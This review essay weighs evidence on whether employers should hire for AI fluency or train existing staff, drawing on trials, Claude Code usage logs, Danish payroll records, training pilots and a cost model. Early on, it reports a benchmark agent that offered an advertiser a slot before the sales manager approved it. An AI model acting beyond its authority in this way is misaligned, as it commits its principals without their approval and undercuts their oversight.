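Astra 6 working alone met 70% of the checks, more than people with the assistant did, but it got everything right on only 9% of the days, compared with their 24%. The test was somewhat biased against Astra 6, because Barres and colleagues had kept only tasks that at least one of four models, including Astra 6, had failed. Still, the result suggests that people can prevent some of the mistakes that spoil an otherwise good day's work.

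Those mistakes often have little to do with technique. In one test, the strongest agent had to rearrange a television schedule, and in two of three attempts it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. The email was competently written, so a supervisor could have caught the mistake only by knowing who was allowed to make that offer, which requires knowledge of the organisation rather than of AI.

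Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 27 points on average, and their estimates bore no relation to their actual scores. An applicant who says she gets reliable results from an agent may therefore be sincere but wrong. The agents are also changing quickly. OpenAI's April 2026 model passed 20% of the tasks on this benchmark, and its November model passed 68%. Trials with models from 2024 therefore probably understate the value of access today, and may be a poor guide to how much skill current tools require.

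### Novices, experts and fluent users

Trials disagree about who benefits most from AI, and the answer matters for hiring.

| Who gained most | Where | What it suggests to an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Customer support, professional writing, consulting tasks that suited the model | The tool supplies the missing skill, so a fluency test adds little |
| Experts in the work | Accounting software, complex and open-ended tasks | Test for domain expertise |
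| People skilled with AI | Self-study of a technical subject | Test for fluency, or provide a structured workflow |
| No clear difference | IT administration | Experience is a poor guide to who will benefit |

The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a well-known study of customer support staff in which the least skilled resolved 30% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the company's most successful agents, so it gave beginners knowledge that the experts already had.

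*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, offers the best explanation of the disagreement. AI narrows the gap between workers when it supplies expertise that weaker workers lack, or when its output is reliably good. It widens the gap or does harm when users have to decide what to accept. This fits the accountants, whose software left them to deal with uncertain suggestions, and the consultants, who did worse on the task that the model could not handle.

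*AI and jobs* (2025), another review, finds that less skilled people gain most from AI on well-defined tasks and more skilled people on complex ones. It also suggests that much of the narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger writers on simple tasks may come from people submitting the AI's text with little or no change. If so, the weaker writers caught up without becoming more skilled, and anybody with the tool could have done the same.

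Percentages can also make novices' gains look larger, because ten points are a 25% gain for a beginner who scored 40 and 12.5% for an expert who scored 80. This cannot explain the consultants' results, in which the weaker group gained 43% and the stronger group 17%. Those gains would be equal in points only if the weaker group had started at about 40% of the stronger group's level, an implausibly large gap between people in the same profession.

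The lack of a clear pattern in IT is weak evidence that experience makes no difference. In the first Microsoft trial, less experienced people seemed to gain more, but the difference could have been due to chance. The second trial included only five people with less than a year's experience, too few to reliably detect an advantage for beginners.

Most trials also measure people only while they have the tool. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, the juniors showed no average gain, and the benefit was concentrated among the seniors. A firm that hires juniors for their skill with AI may get good drafts without the juniors becoming better lawyers, and it will eventually need people who can judge the quality of a draft.

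Together, the trials support testing applicants for domain expertise more than for AI fluency. They would support a fluency requirement only for jobs in which users must constantly judge unreliable output and cannot rely on a template to do so. Even in those jobs, knowledge of the work often explains the difference in results.

### From a task to a working week

Time saved on a task matters to an employer only in proportion to how much of the week the task takes up:

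weekly saving = share of the week spent on the task × share of the task's time saved − share of the week spent on extra checking

Suppose an identity administrator works 40 hours a week and spends five of them on access policies. The 43% saving in Microsoft's trial would free 2.15 hours, or 5.4% of her week. If she then spends an extra half-hour reviewing the agent's changes, the saving falls to 1.65 hours, or 4.1%, and she could do about 4% more work in the same time. If the 43% saving applied to her whole job, she could do 75% more (1 ÷ 0.57).

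The accounting figures are similar in size. Accountants who used AI extensively spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or 3.4 hours less in a 40-hour week. They spent more time communicating with clients and checking quality, so the benefit may be better service rather than more sets of accounts. In a year-long study commissioned by ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, 74% of respondents said that generative AI helped them finish certain tasks faster, but only 22% reported a marked rise in their overall output, according to The Accountant.

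The same arithmetic applies to fluency. In an invented example, a fluent administrator saves 60% of the time on access policies and a beginner with the same agent saves 25%. Over the week, the difference comes to only 1.75 hours, or 4.4%, and an employer could easily lose more than that by choosing the weaker administrator overall. If AI tools could help with 20 hours of the week instead of five, the same difference in skill would save seven hours, or 17.5%, and screening for it would be much easier to justify. Agents that can handle most of a working day are moving office jobs in that direction, but they may also need less skill to direct, which would shrink the gap between the two administrators.

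## Records of how people use AI at work

In most trials, people do a few tasks over a short period. Records of ordinary work cover many more people over months or years, so they can show how much more some workers get out of the same tool than others. AI companies log their users' requests and the AI's responses, and researchers in Denmark have matched workers' answers about AI use to their payroll records. But the people in these records chose whether and how much to use AI, so a gap between heavy and light users may have little to do with skill.

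### The Claude Code study

Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the source of the example of the accountant and her reconciliation script, covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, read the transcripts and classified each session, and no researcher read them.

The model inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary, legal filings and financial reports. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as a sign that the user codes for a living. If a lawyer built a script to flag missing clauses in contracts, the session belonged under legal occupations. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

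It also rated expertise on a five-point scale, based on how users instructed and corrected the agent. Each rating applies to one task, so the same person can be an expert in one session and a novice in the next. For example, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if it satisfied two classifiers. One used the whole transcript to classify the user's result as success, partial success or failure, and the other checked for hard evidence such as passing tests. A third classifier checked for signs of trouble, such as errors, repeated attempts and complaints. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions that had no clear goal.

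Many users presumably leave once they have what they want, without running a test or telling the agent that the result was right, so a low rate of verified success doesn't mean that most sessions failed.

### Knowing the work and knowing how to code

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Including partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, and this confirmation counts as evidence of success.

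Expertise at the task made a bigger difference.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

An abandoned session is one that the model classified as a failure and that produced no code. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt.

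Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand the problem, not on whether they trained as programmers. The five-point gap between occupations is much smaller than the gap of at least 13 points between novices and intermediate users. Moving from intermediate to expert added little, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit. For an employer filling an accounting job that includes light programming, this suggests that a coding background matters less than knowing accounting, and that a competent accountant will get almost as much from the agent as an outstanding one.

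The study can't fully separate knowledge of a task's subject from knowledge of coding, because in a software task the subject is software. Anthropic's own example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of the code and the technical environment, so some of the gap between novices and experts is a gap in coding knowledge. The comparison between occupations is better evidence that people can manage without coding knowledge, although a job title is a rough guide to who can code.

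Another overlap, more important for hiring, is that fluent AI users also give precise instructions and ask for checks. The rating cannot distinguish an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules from one who has also learned that an agent needs them spelled out. The study is therefore stronger evidence against requiring coding skills than against requiring AI fluency.

### Limits of the grading

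The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which probably exaggerates the link between them. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and the tests also provide evidence to verify success. Anthropic checked some classifications against automatic logs and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as coding contained code changes. Logs don't record how much a user knows, so the expertise rating is harder to check.

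The users also chose the tool themselves, like Austin Lau, the marketer who taught himself Claude Code in a week. People who install a coding agent by choice are probably more persistent than their colleagues, so the 29% success rate outside software is a poor guide to how accountants would do if their employer told all of them to use one.

Nobody tracked what happened after the session ended, so a script that passed its tests but was never used counts the same as one that closes the books every month. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if people who can't code believe they can use it. The poor results for novices don't serve that interest, so they are somewhat more credible than the nearly equal results across occupations.

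### Practice with the tool

How long someone has used an AI tool measures practice more directly than a rating of expertise does. In the March report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using data from one week in February. An AI model that graded the conversations rated the longer-standing users successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, such as corporate valuation. It was about 4 points after further adjustments for the choice of model, the country and the type of use.

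Even that may overstate how much people learn from practice. People who got poor results are more likely to have stopped using Claude, and the analysis could not include them. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

If practice explained the whole gap, an accountant with six months' experience using AI would succeed in about four more of every 100 conversations than a newer user. That would rarely justify rejecting the newer user if they were the better accountant. The gap could be wider in difficult office work, since many of these conversations were about personal topics, such as recipes or sports scores, where there is little to learn.

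### What heavy users do more of

The gaps between heavy and typical users are much larger. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), workers who use ChatGPT more than 95% of their peers send six times as many messages as the median worker and 17 times as many about coding. In OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang*, the typical power user uses seven times as many reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working out an answer) as the typical user. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), the top 10% of companies generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user in June as those in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January.

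In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 87% of leaders said their AI "super-users" were at least five times as productive as employees who were not embracing AI. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 2,400 people in five countries with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Half of the respondents were top executives.

| Gap | What the company counted | Who it compared |
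|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Messages | Workers at the 95th percentile and the median (OpenAI) |
| 7 times | Reasoning tokens | Power users and typical users (OpenAI) |
| 8.3 times | Output tokens per active user | Top 10% and middle 10% of companies (OpenAI) |
| 5 times | Hours that users said they saved | Users with about seven types of task and with about four (OpenAI) |
| 4.5 times | Hours that users said they saved | Super-users and "laggards" (Writer) |
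| At least 5 times | Leaders' opinion of productivity | Super-users and "laggards" (Writer) |

None of these figures measures finished work. The first three also come from ranking people or companies by a quantity and then comparing them on that same quantity, which guarantees a gap. Ranking staff by emails sent would also produce a gap, but few managers would treat that ranking as a measure of productivity.

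Token counts have the same weakness as Meta's ranking of its staff, because running agents for longer raises the count even if the agents do nothing useful. Codex accounted for 64% of the output tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value.

Hours saved are a closer measure of productivity, but they depend on how much people use AI as well as how good they are at it. If every type of task saved the same amount of time, people who use AI for seven types would save 1.75 times as much as people who use it for four. The rest of the fivefold gap OpenAI reported could come from using AI more often for each type, from greater skill or from more generous estimates of the time saved. heise online also objected, in *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies*, that OpenAI had not disclosed the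 size or origin of the participating companies.

Writer's own figures contradict its leaders' estimate that super-users are five times as productive as laggards. Super-users reported saving nearly 9 hours a week and laggards 2. If both work 40 hours a week, a super-user needs about 31 hours for work that used to take 40, and a laggard needs 38. The super-user could therefore produce about 23% more than the laggard (38 ÷ 31).

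*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a Gallup survey. Among people who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% said it had improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp warns that this does not prove that adding uses raises productivity, because people who see more value in AI may look for more ways to use it.

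### A fivefold gap without any effect

Selection alone can make heavy users look several times as productive as light users. Suppose a company gives 100 marketers an AI writing tool that has no effect on their output. Twenty of them write emails and advertisements, and each finishes 25 pieces a month. The other 80 organise events and finish three pieces each. The writers have more use for the tool, so 16 of them become heavy users, compared with four of the event organisers.

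| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Writers (25 pieces each) | 16 people | 4 people |
| Event organisers (3 pieces each) | 4 people | 76 people |
| Pieces a month | 412 | 328 |
| Pieces per person | 20.6 | 4.1 |

The heavy users finish five times as many pieces per person, although the tool had no effect. A company-wide average can compare writers with event organisers in this way without anyone noticing. If both groups did the same job and the heavy users were more able, the gap would be smaller, but AI still would not have caused it.

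The company could find the mistake by comparing writers only with other writers. It could also check the heavy users' output before the tool arrived, when they already finished 20.6 pieces a month each.

### Payroll records in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard made this kind of before-and-after comparison of people's pay in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and updated it in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In November and December 2024, they invited 115,000 Danish workers to answer questions about AI chatbots, and about 25,000 did. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots could save a lot of time, including accounting, marketing, HR and IT support. Statistics Denmark then linked their answers to monthly records of earnings and hours.

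Chatbot users earned more than non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% otherwise. These gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and did not widen afterwards, so they don't show that AI skills raised pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people whose employers provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

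Job advertisements suggested that AI skills might raise office workers' pay by between zero and 15%. The Danish records point to the bottom of that range for people who stay in their jobs, at least until the end of 2024. They also show how a pay premium of 4–9% can appear even when employers pay nothing for the skill.

The exception was that, by December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, most clearly into IT support. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, so this difference is not an estimate of AI's effect on earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help newcomers make up for missing expertise, but people who have just started an unfamiliar job may also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. There was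 no such effect among accountants, who need years of formal education.

In Denmark, employers that encouraged chatbots had similar changes in headcount and in the mix of people they hired to other employers. Rigid employment rules are unlikely to explain this, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

The study measured chatbot use rather than fluency, and a person who uses a chatbot every day may still use it badly. Its data end in 2024, before agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork had spread to office staff. The results are good evidence that chatbots had not yet changed pay, but much weaker evidence about what employers will pay for skill with agents.

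### Why big gaps in use leave small gaps in output

Humlum and Vestergaard's survey also asked how much time chatbots saved. The table covers everyone in each occupation who had ever used one for work.

| Occupation | Users who saved any time | Users who saved an hour or more on days they used it | Average saving, share of working hours | Average saving in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 89.8% | 33.4% | 6.1% | 2.4 hours |
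| HR | 84.4% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 1.4 hours |
| IT support | 76.0% | 18.2% | 3.5% | 1.4 hours |
| Accounting | 70.9% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.6 hours |

OpenAI's figure of 40–60 minutes per active day is much higher, but the two can both be right, because 50 minutes is only 2% of the working week for someone who uses ChatGPT one day a week. OpenAI also found that accounting and finance staff saved the most time per message, while Danish accountants saved less time overall than any other group except teachers. These results could both be right if accountants seldom use AI but choose tasks where it helps a lot.

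Even a large difference in time saved implies a modest difference in output. Humlum and Vestergaard counted a saving of an hour or more as 90 minutes, so someone who saves that much every day saves 18.8% of an eight-hour day. They counted a saving of 15 to 60 minutes as 37.5 minutes, so someone who saves that much once a week saves 1.6% of the week. The daily user saves 12 times as much time but would produce only about 21% more (0.984 ÷ 0.812) if both spent the saved time on more of the same work.

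Among users who saved time with AI, 85% spent some of it on different tasks and 29% on more of the same. An HR specialist who writes job advertisements faster and spends the saved hour talking to employees may do her job better without producing more advertisements. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the workers who reported the largest gains most often said that AI let them do new kinds of tasks, which a count of their usual output would not include.

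AI also creates work. Among Danish users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12% said the tools had increased their workload. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks workers described involved checking the quality of AI output or making sure AI use met legal and ethical standards.

A gain in output must then reach the worker's pay. Rigid pay scales could prevent that, but at least 70% of the Danish accountants, marketers, HR staff and IT support staff under collective agreements had their pay settled locally, so their employers could reward them. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may accept easier or more interesting work instead of higher pay, or may overestimate the time they save. Employers may also not notice small savings, such as an accountant finishing 40 minutes earlier each week.

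People report productivity gains from AI much more often than gains in pay. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Among the Danish chatbot users, 97.7% said AI had not affected their earnings.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Those who more often handed Claude whole tasks were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay over the next year. Their optimism is weak evidence about future pay, because people who already like the tool may both delegate more and expect more from it. The respondents were also not typical of American workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of workers nationally.

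### How many people use AI every week

Most people in an occupation should already be using AI before an employer expects everyone in it to do so. Surveys differ widely on how many do, mainly because their respondents and wording differ. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025) reports the highest figure, from senior leaders of large American companies. Oliver Wyman Forum's *Employees Share Where AI Adoption Has Hit Critical Mass* covers several countries.

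| Survey | Date | People asked | Measure of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | November–December 2024 | Danes in 11 AI-exposed occupations | A chatbot for work, weekly | 35% |
| Knowledge at Wharton | 2025 | More than 800 senior leaders | AI weekly | 82% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | 2025 | US workers | AI at work "regularly" | About 43% |
| Kemp, for Gallup | Second quarter of 2026 | US employees | AI in their role a few times a week or more | 30% |
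| Oliver Wyman Forum | Undated | More than 17,000 people worldwide | AI at work "regularly" | Just over half |

According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees who manage nobody. This gap may help explain why so many executives call AI essential. The two surveys that use the word "regularly" are hard to compare with the rest because respondents decide for themselves how often that is.

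No equally good current figure exists for marketing, HR, finance and IT operations separately. In the Danish survey, marketers and software developers reported the most use, and accountants' small time savings suggest that they used chatbots less or for fewer purposes. The 35% average is also two years old. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 41-fold in recruiting and 26-fold in marketing between February and the summer of 2026, but without the starting numbers these multiples don't show how common use is. A reasonable guess is that more than half of marketers now use AI every week, along with roughly half of HR and IT staff and fewer than half of accountants.

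Weekly use is a much lower standard than fluency, and it depends heavily on the employer. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. Gallup found a similar difference in American organisations that had adopted AI, where 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees.

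Some of that difference may arise because keen users seek out such workplaces or notice encouragement that their colleagues miss. But chatbot policies varied widely between otherwise similar Danish firms, and firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained almost none of the variation within an occupation. So an accountant's record of AI use may depend as much on where she has worked as on how well she would use the tools in a new job.

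## Training workers already in the job

A few hours of training can get many more office workers to use AI tools, including older workers who seldom start on their own. It is much less clear whether training makes them fluent, because most studies measure how often people use the tools and few assess the work they produce. An employer deciding whether to hire a good accountant without AI skills and train her needs evidence about how well people work with the tools after training.

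### Trials that vary the training

Most workplace trials of AI test the effect of giving workers a tool rather than teaching them to use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed 7,137 workers in several industries for six months, half of whom were given Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. To measure the effect of training, a trial has to give everyone the same tool and vary only the training.

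Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran such a trial with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, including marketing, HR and finance staff, during a one-day training event. All had Copilot. Half received standard lessons on its interface, features and basic prompts, and the other half received "partnership training", which taught them to treat Copilot as a thought partner. Everyone then worked alone on a reply to concerns about AI at Gap, covering privacy, job losses and energy use.

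A language model marked the replies out of 20. The partnership group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a fifth of the time. The marking was also so generous that it was hard to tell the replies apart, with 68% getting full marks. Human markers gave a sample of the replies an average of 11.8. Among people who handed in a reply, 77% of the partnership group and 62% of the standard group got full marks, but Farach and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing how many replies had got full marks.

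Even that advantage disappears when the count includes people who handed in nothing. They made up 55% of the partnership group and 37% of the standard group. Of everyone assigned to each group, 35% in the partnership group and 39% in the standard group got full marks. The less confident people in the partnership group may have given up.

In a difficult first exercise, pairs planned how their department would adopt AI. The standard group worked in the morning and could use Copilot however they liked. The partnership group worked in the afternoon and had to discuss the plan on a video call, then let Copilot draft it from the transcript. Each group had 97 pairs, and 93 finished in the standard group compared with 71 in the partnership group. The standard group's plans scored an average of 15.6 out of 22, and the partnership group's averaged 10.7.

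About a third of that gap reflects the model's bias toward longer documents, and tiredness may explain some of the rest. Many afternoon pairs also never worked as instructed. Of the 165 people who described what happened, 77 could not meet their partner. The result is a reasonable warning against making everyone use AI in one prescribed way. Everyone in the trial received training, so it cannot show whether either course is better than none.

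Larger trials are under way at banks. A team that includes researchers from the Spanish bank BBVA and from OpenAI registered one with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes four equal groups of employees, who get short training sessions, emails encouraging them to use AI, both, or neither. The trial was due to end in October 2026, and the team does not appear to have published results.

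Its main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. That is a poor measure of skill, because someone who learns to write one good request instead of five bad ones will appear to use AI less. Roldan Mones (2026) registered a trial that comes closer to measuring output, *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training*. It tests whether a short, intensive in-person course for relationship managers at a global bank produces measurable value for the bank, and whether it narrows or widens the gaps between workers.

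### A few hours of training in Britain

Public First's *A people-first skills pilot, exploring AI adoption in the workplace* (2025) reports much larger changes after training that the research company studied with Google. School staff, trade union members and people in small and medium-sized businesses received 2.5 to 5 hours of lessons. Public First surveyed them before the lessons, immediately afterwards and three months later. The share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 37% to 71%.

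| Participants | Weekly use before | Weekly use three months later | Daily use before | Daily use three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36% | 75% | 18% | 45% |
| Over 55 | 23% | 62% | 13% | 35% |
| Women over 55 | 17% | 56% | 9% | 29% |

The pilot had no untrained comparison group, but the general spread of AI can explain only a little of this, because the share of British workers using generative AI at work rose only from 28% to 34% over roughly the same period. A more serious problem is that people who had stopped using AI may have been less likely to answer the last survey, which about 300 people completed. Public First acknowledges that the pilot was not a formal academic study.

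Most British workers in Public First's wider polls were already confident that they could use AI, but a majority thought it was irrelevant to their jobs. An afternoon course can correct that impression by showing people that AI speeds up one of their own tasks. Some participants also needed their employer's explicit permission before using AI felt fair. A course like this gets people started but does not make them fluent. One participant said that "confidence comes more from using the tools rather than from the training".

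Participants estimated that AI saved them about 122 hours a year, and Public First calculates a return of £10 for every £1 spent on training. Both figures look too high for accountants. Danish accountants who used chatbots saved about 0.6 hours a week, or 28 hours over a 46-week working year. If the return is proportional to the hours saved, it would fall to between £2 and £3 for every £1. That would still justify a short course if the firm can use time saved in small amounts.

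### What the courses teach

Marketing, HR and finance staff have taken Gap's partnership course, which Farach and colleagues adapted from Conor Grennan's AI Mindset programme. The course discourages treating AI as a search engine, compares AI to a smart intern and gives guided practice in refining a request over several rounds.

An HR specialist who has to answer employees who fear losing their jobs to AI could treat Copilot as a search engine, asking for a statement on AI and jobs and copying the result. She could instead treat it as an intern and explain which teams will use the tool, what managers have already promised and what employees asked at the last staff meeting. She would then ask for a draft and the objections a sceptical colleague would raise, and send the draft back with corrections.

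These are useful habits, but the trial did not test whether people checked the result. Markers scored each reply for understanding of the concerns, proposed communication inside and outside the company, and completeness, but not for accuracy. A reply that promised something Gap had never decided on could still have scored well.

Other courses focused more on the participants' own work. In Public First's pilot, small businesses could choose a full day in person or five one-hour webinars and four half-hour lunchtime sessions. The webinar series used case studies from sales, marketing and operations. Union members had three one-hour sessions on the basics of AI, responsible use and writing prompts, with tasks such as improving emails and business documents. Participants especially liked the sessions on prompting and refining requests. Three months later, 70% of them had found a use for AI that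 the course had not taught, which suggests they could apply the lessons to their own jobs.

Public First found no significant difference between online and in-person lessons in its pilot. It varied the content to suit each group, so it is unclear from the results whether prompting lessons or practice on real tasks helped more. Employees may learn as much from colleagues as from courses. *Beyond Training* (2025) examines how American employees learn Copilot through trial and error, conversations with colleagues and their own exploration. BBVA combines courses with learning from colleagues. It provided more than 280,000 hours of AI training in 2025, and more than 90,000 of its employees belong to a network that shares knowledge and runs its own workshops and mentoring. Divided equally among those employees, the training would come to about three hours each.

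The evidence is weakest on teaching people to check AI's output. Public First's participants said they had begun to compare several tools and to think about confidential data, but nobody tested whether they caught more mistakes. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) recruited 313 American adults online and gave some of them a role-playing exercise about how a language model is trained. Afterwards, those participants rated their AI literacy a little over half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group did. But a higher self-rating is weak evidence of better judgement, since the people in the simulated working days could not tell how well they had done.

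Anand and Idan recommend short training in how to prompt AI and check its answers, because people with those skills gained the most from ChatGPT in their experiment. The 179 participants were students, mostly engineering undergraduates, who studied for at least nine hours over three days. Some beginners with ChatGPT studied an extra hour a day, some could work together, and some received a map of topics, which narrowed the spread of results. None of the participants took the recommended training, so the experiment cannot show whether it works.

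An accountancy firm could cheaply test a course on checking drafts. It could plant five errors in a draft commentary on costs and count how many each accountant finds. It could then train half of them, chosen at random, repeat the test with a new draft, and train the rest later. Testing them again after six months would show whether the habit had lasted.

### How long the skill lasts

Little is known about training's effects beyond three months. Public First's follow-up ended at that point, and the European bank trial is designed to measure whether employees are still using AI in weeks five to eight. In Public First's pilot, 47% of school staff were using AI daily after three months, although 57% had expected to. In the small businesses, 60% were using it daily, almost exactly the share that had expected to.

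A decline in use does not necessarily mean that people have forgotten what they learned. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) compared how staff at an American state transport department expected to use Copilot with how they reported using it after a pilot. They had expected it to help with almost everything but reported using it more selectively. Use for data, charts and presentations fell furthest below expectations, while use for communication and summaries held up, particularly among people who remained positive about the tool. Someone who stops using Copilot for charts because the numbers are wrong has become more fluent, even though they send fewer messages.

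New tools also make some lessons obsolete. A prompt template written for a chat assistant is less useful with an agent that opens the files itself, but an accountant's knowledge of which entries tend to be wrong is useful with both. Zapier raised its minimum standard after a year, so an employee who took only one course, in 2025, could have fallen below it by 2026. Employers should therefore expect to pay for regular refreshers, both for the workers they train and for recruits who were already fluent when hired.

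### Who gets training

Employers expect AI skills more often than they help workers acquire them. LinkedIn has reported that two-thirds of executives expect their staff to build AI skills, while fewer than half of professionals feel supported in doing so. In the Danish survey of 11 occupations, most employers encouraged chatbot use by late 2024, but only 30% of workers had received training.

In Public First's polls of British workers, 71% of those who used AI at work had started on their own initiative, and 28% had been asked or encouraged to by their employer. About six months later, the 28% had fallen to 22%. Women over 55 were a quarter as likely as men under 35 to use AI. Public First recommends that employers publish clear policies on which tools staff may use and for what, which would cost much less than a course.

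Breakdowns by age, sex or seniority are much easier to find for AI use than for offers of training courses. Gaps in use still matter for hiring, because an employer that requires fluency without teaching it will mostly recruit people who taught themselves. The Public First pilot shows that such gaps can shrink, as women started almost level with participants as a whole and finished slightly ahead. In Denmark, the gender gap was also smaller where employers encouraged chatbot use.

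### Certificates and public programmes

A certificate could save applicants from proving the same skill to every employer, but recruiters have so far given AI certificates little more weight than an applicant's unsupported claim to have the skill. Their caution is reasonable, because a certificate for finishing a short course doesn't show whether the holder can find a mistake in a draft. Public First wants the British government to accredit short AI modules as "micro credits" that count towards larger qualifications. Recruiters would have more reason to value these credits if each module ended in a practical test.

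In the United States, the Labor Department's voluntary AI literacy framework can influence what courses teach, but it doesn't require employers to offer them.

European employers have a legal duty concerning their staff's AI literacy, but the EU weakened it in 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, used to require organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The EU said that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

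*AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains what the duty still requires. The duty applies to organisations of any size or sector, so it covers an accountancy firm whose staff use a chatbot, and it extends to contractors who use AI on the firm's behalf. The firm must take account of what these people already know, how they use AI and whom that use affects. It does not have to bring them to a particular level, buy a certified course or appoint an AI officer. The regulator still recommends keeping training records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed.

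The regulator suggests teaching the basics of data and AI first, then the organisation's own systems and their risks, and finally lessons for each role. It also recommends refresher training as the tools change. Organisations can find examples in the European Commission's repository of AI literacy practices, which was compiled from two surveys and is described in data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*.

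Article 4 applies to an organisation's existing staff and does not regulate hiring. A European firm may still prefer applicants with AI skills. But because the firm must support its staff's AI literacy anyway, it would find it harder to argue in a discrimination case that teaching a new recruit the basics was impractical.

### The cost of hiring against the cost of training

Suppose a company needs an accountant who is fluent with AI for the next three years. It can recruit one from outside or train one it already employs. The costs are:

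hiring = pay premium + recruitment + output lost while the recruit learns the firm

training = course fee + paid hours + output lost while the accountant catches up + added chance of leaving × cost of a replacement

The example assumes a salary of $70,000 and a pay premium of 5%, within the range of zero to 15% suggested by the pay data. All the inputs are invented except the premium and the training hours. The accountant trains for 40 hours, about the length of the week for which Zapier stopped normal work. A fluent accountant gets 5% more done, and the trainee closes that gap steadily over six months. Recruitment costs $7,000, and a new recruit works at half speed for three months. Training makes the accountant five percentage points more likely to leave.

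| Cost over three years | Hire a fluent accountant | Train a current one |
|---|---|---|
| Pay premium | $10,500 | – |
| Recruitment | $7,000 | – |
| Learning the firm | $8,750 | – |
| Course fee | – | $500 |
| Paid hours in training | – | $1,350 |
| Catching up | – | $880 |
| Added chance of leaving | – | $790 |
| Total | $26,250 | $3,520 |

On these figures, replacing a competent accountant to obtain AI skills makes no sense. Even without severance pay, recruiting a replacement and giving them time to learn the firm costs more than four times as much as training the current accountant.

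The comparison is closer when the company already has a vacancy, because it must then pay for recruitment and for the new hire's time learning the firm, whomever it chooses. A fluent applicant costs an extra $10,500 and one who needs training costs an extra $3,520, so training is cheaper if the premium is above about 1.7%. If fluent applicants cost no more than others, hiring one is the better choice, provided she is as good an accountant.

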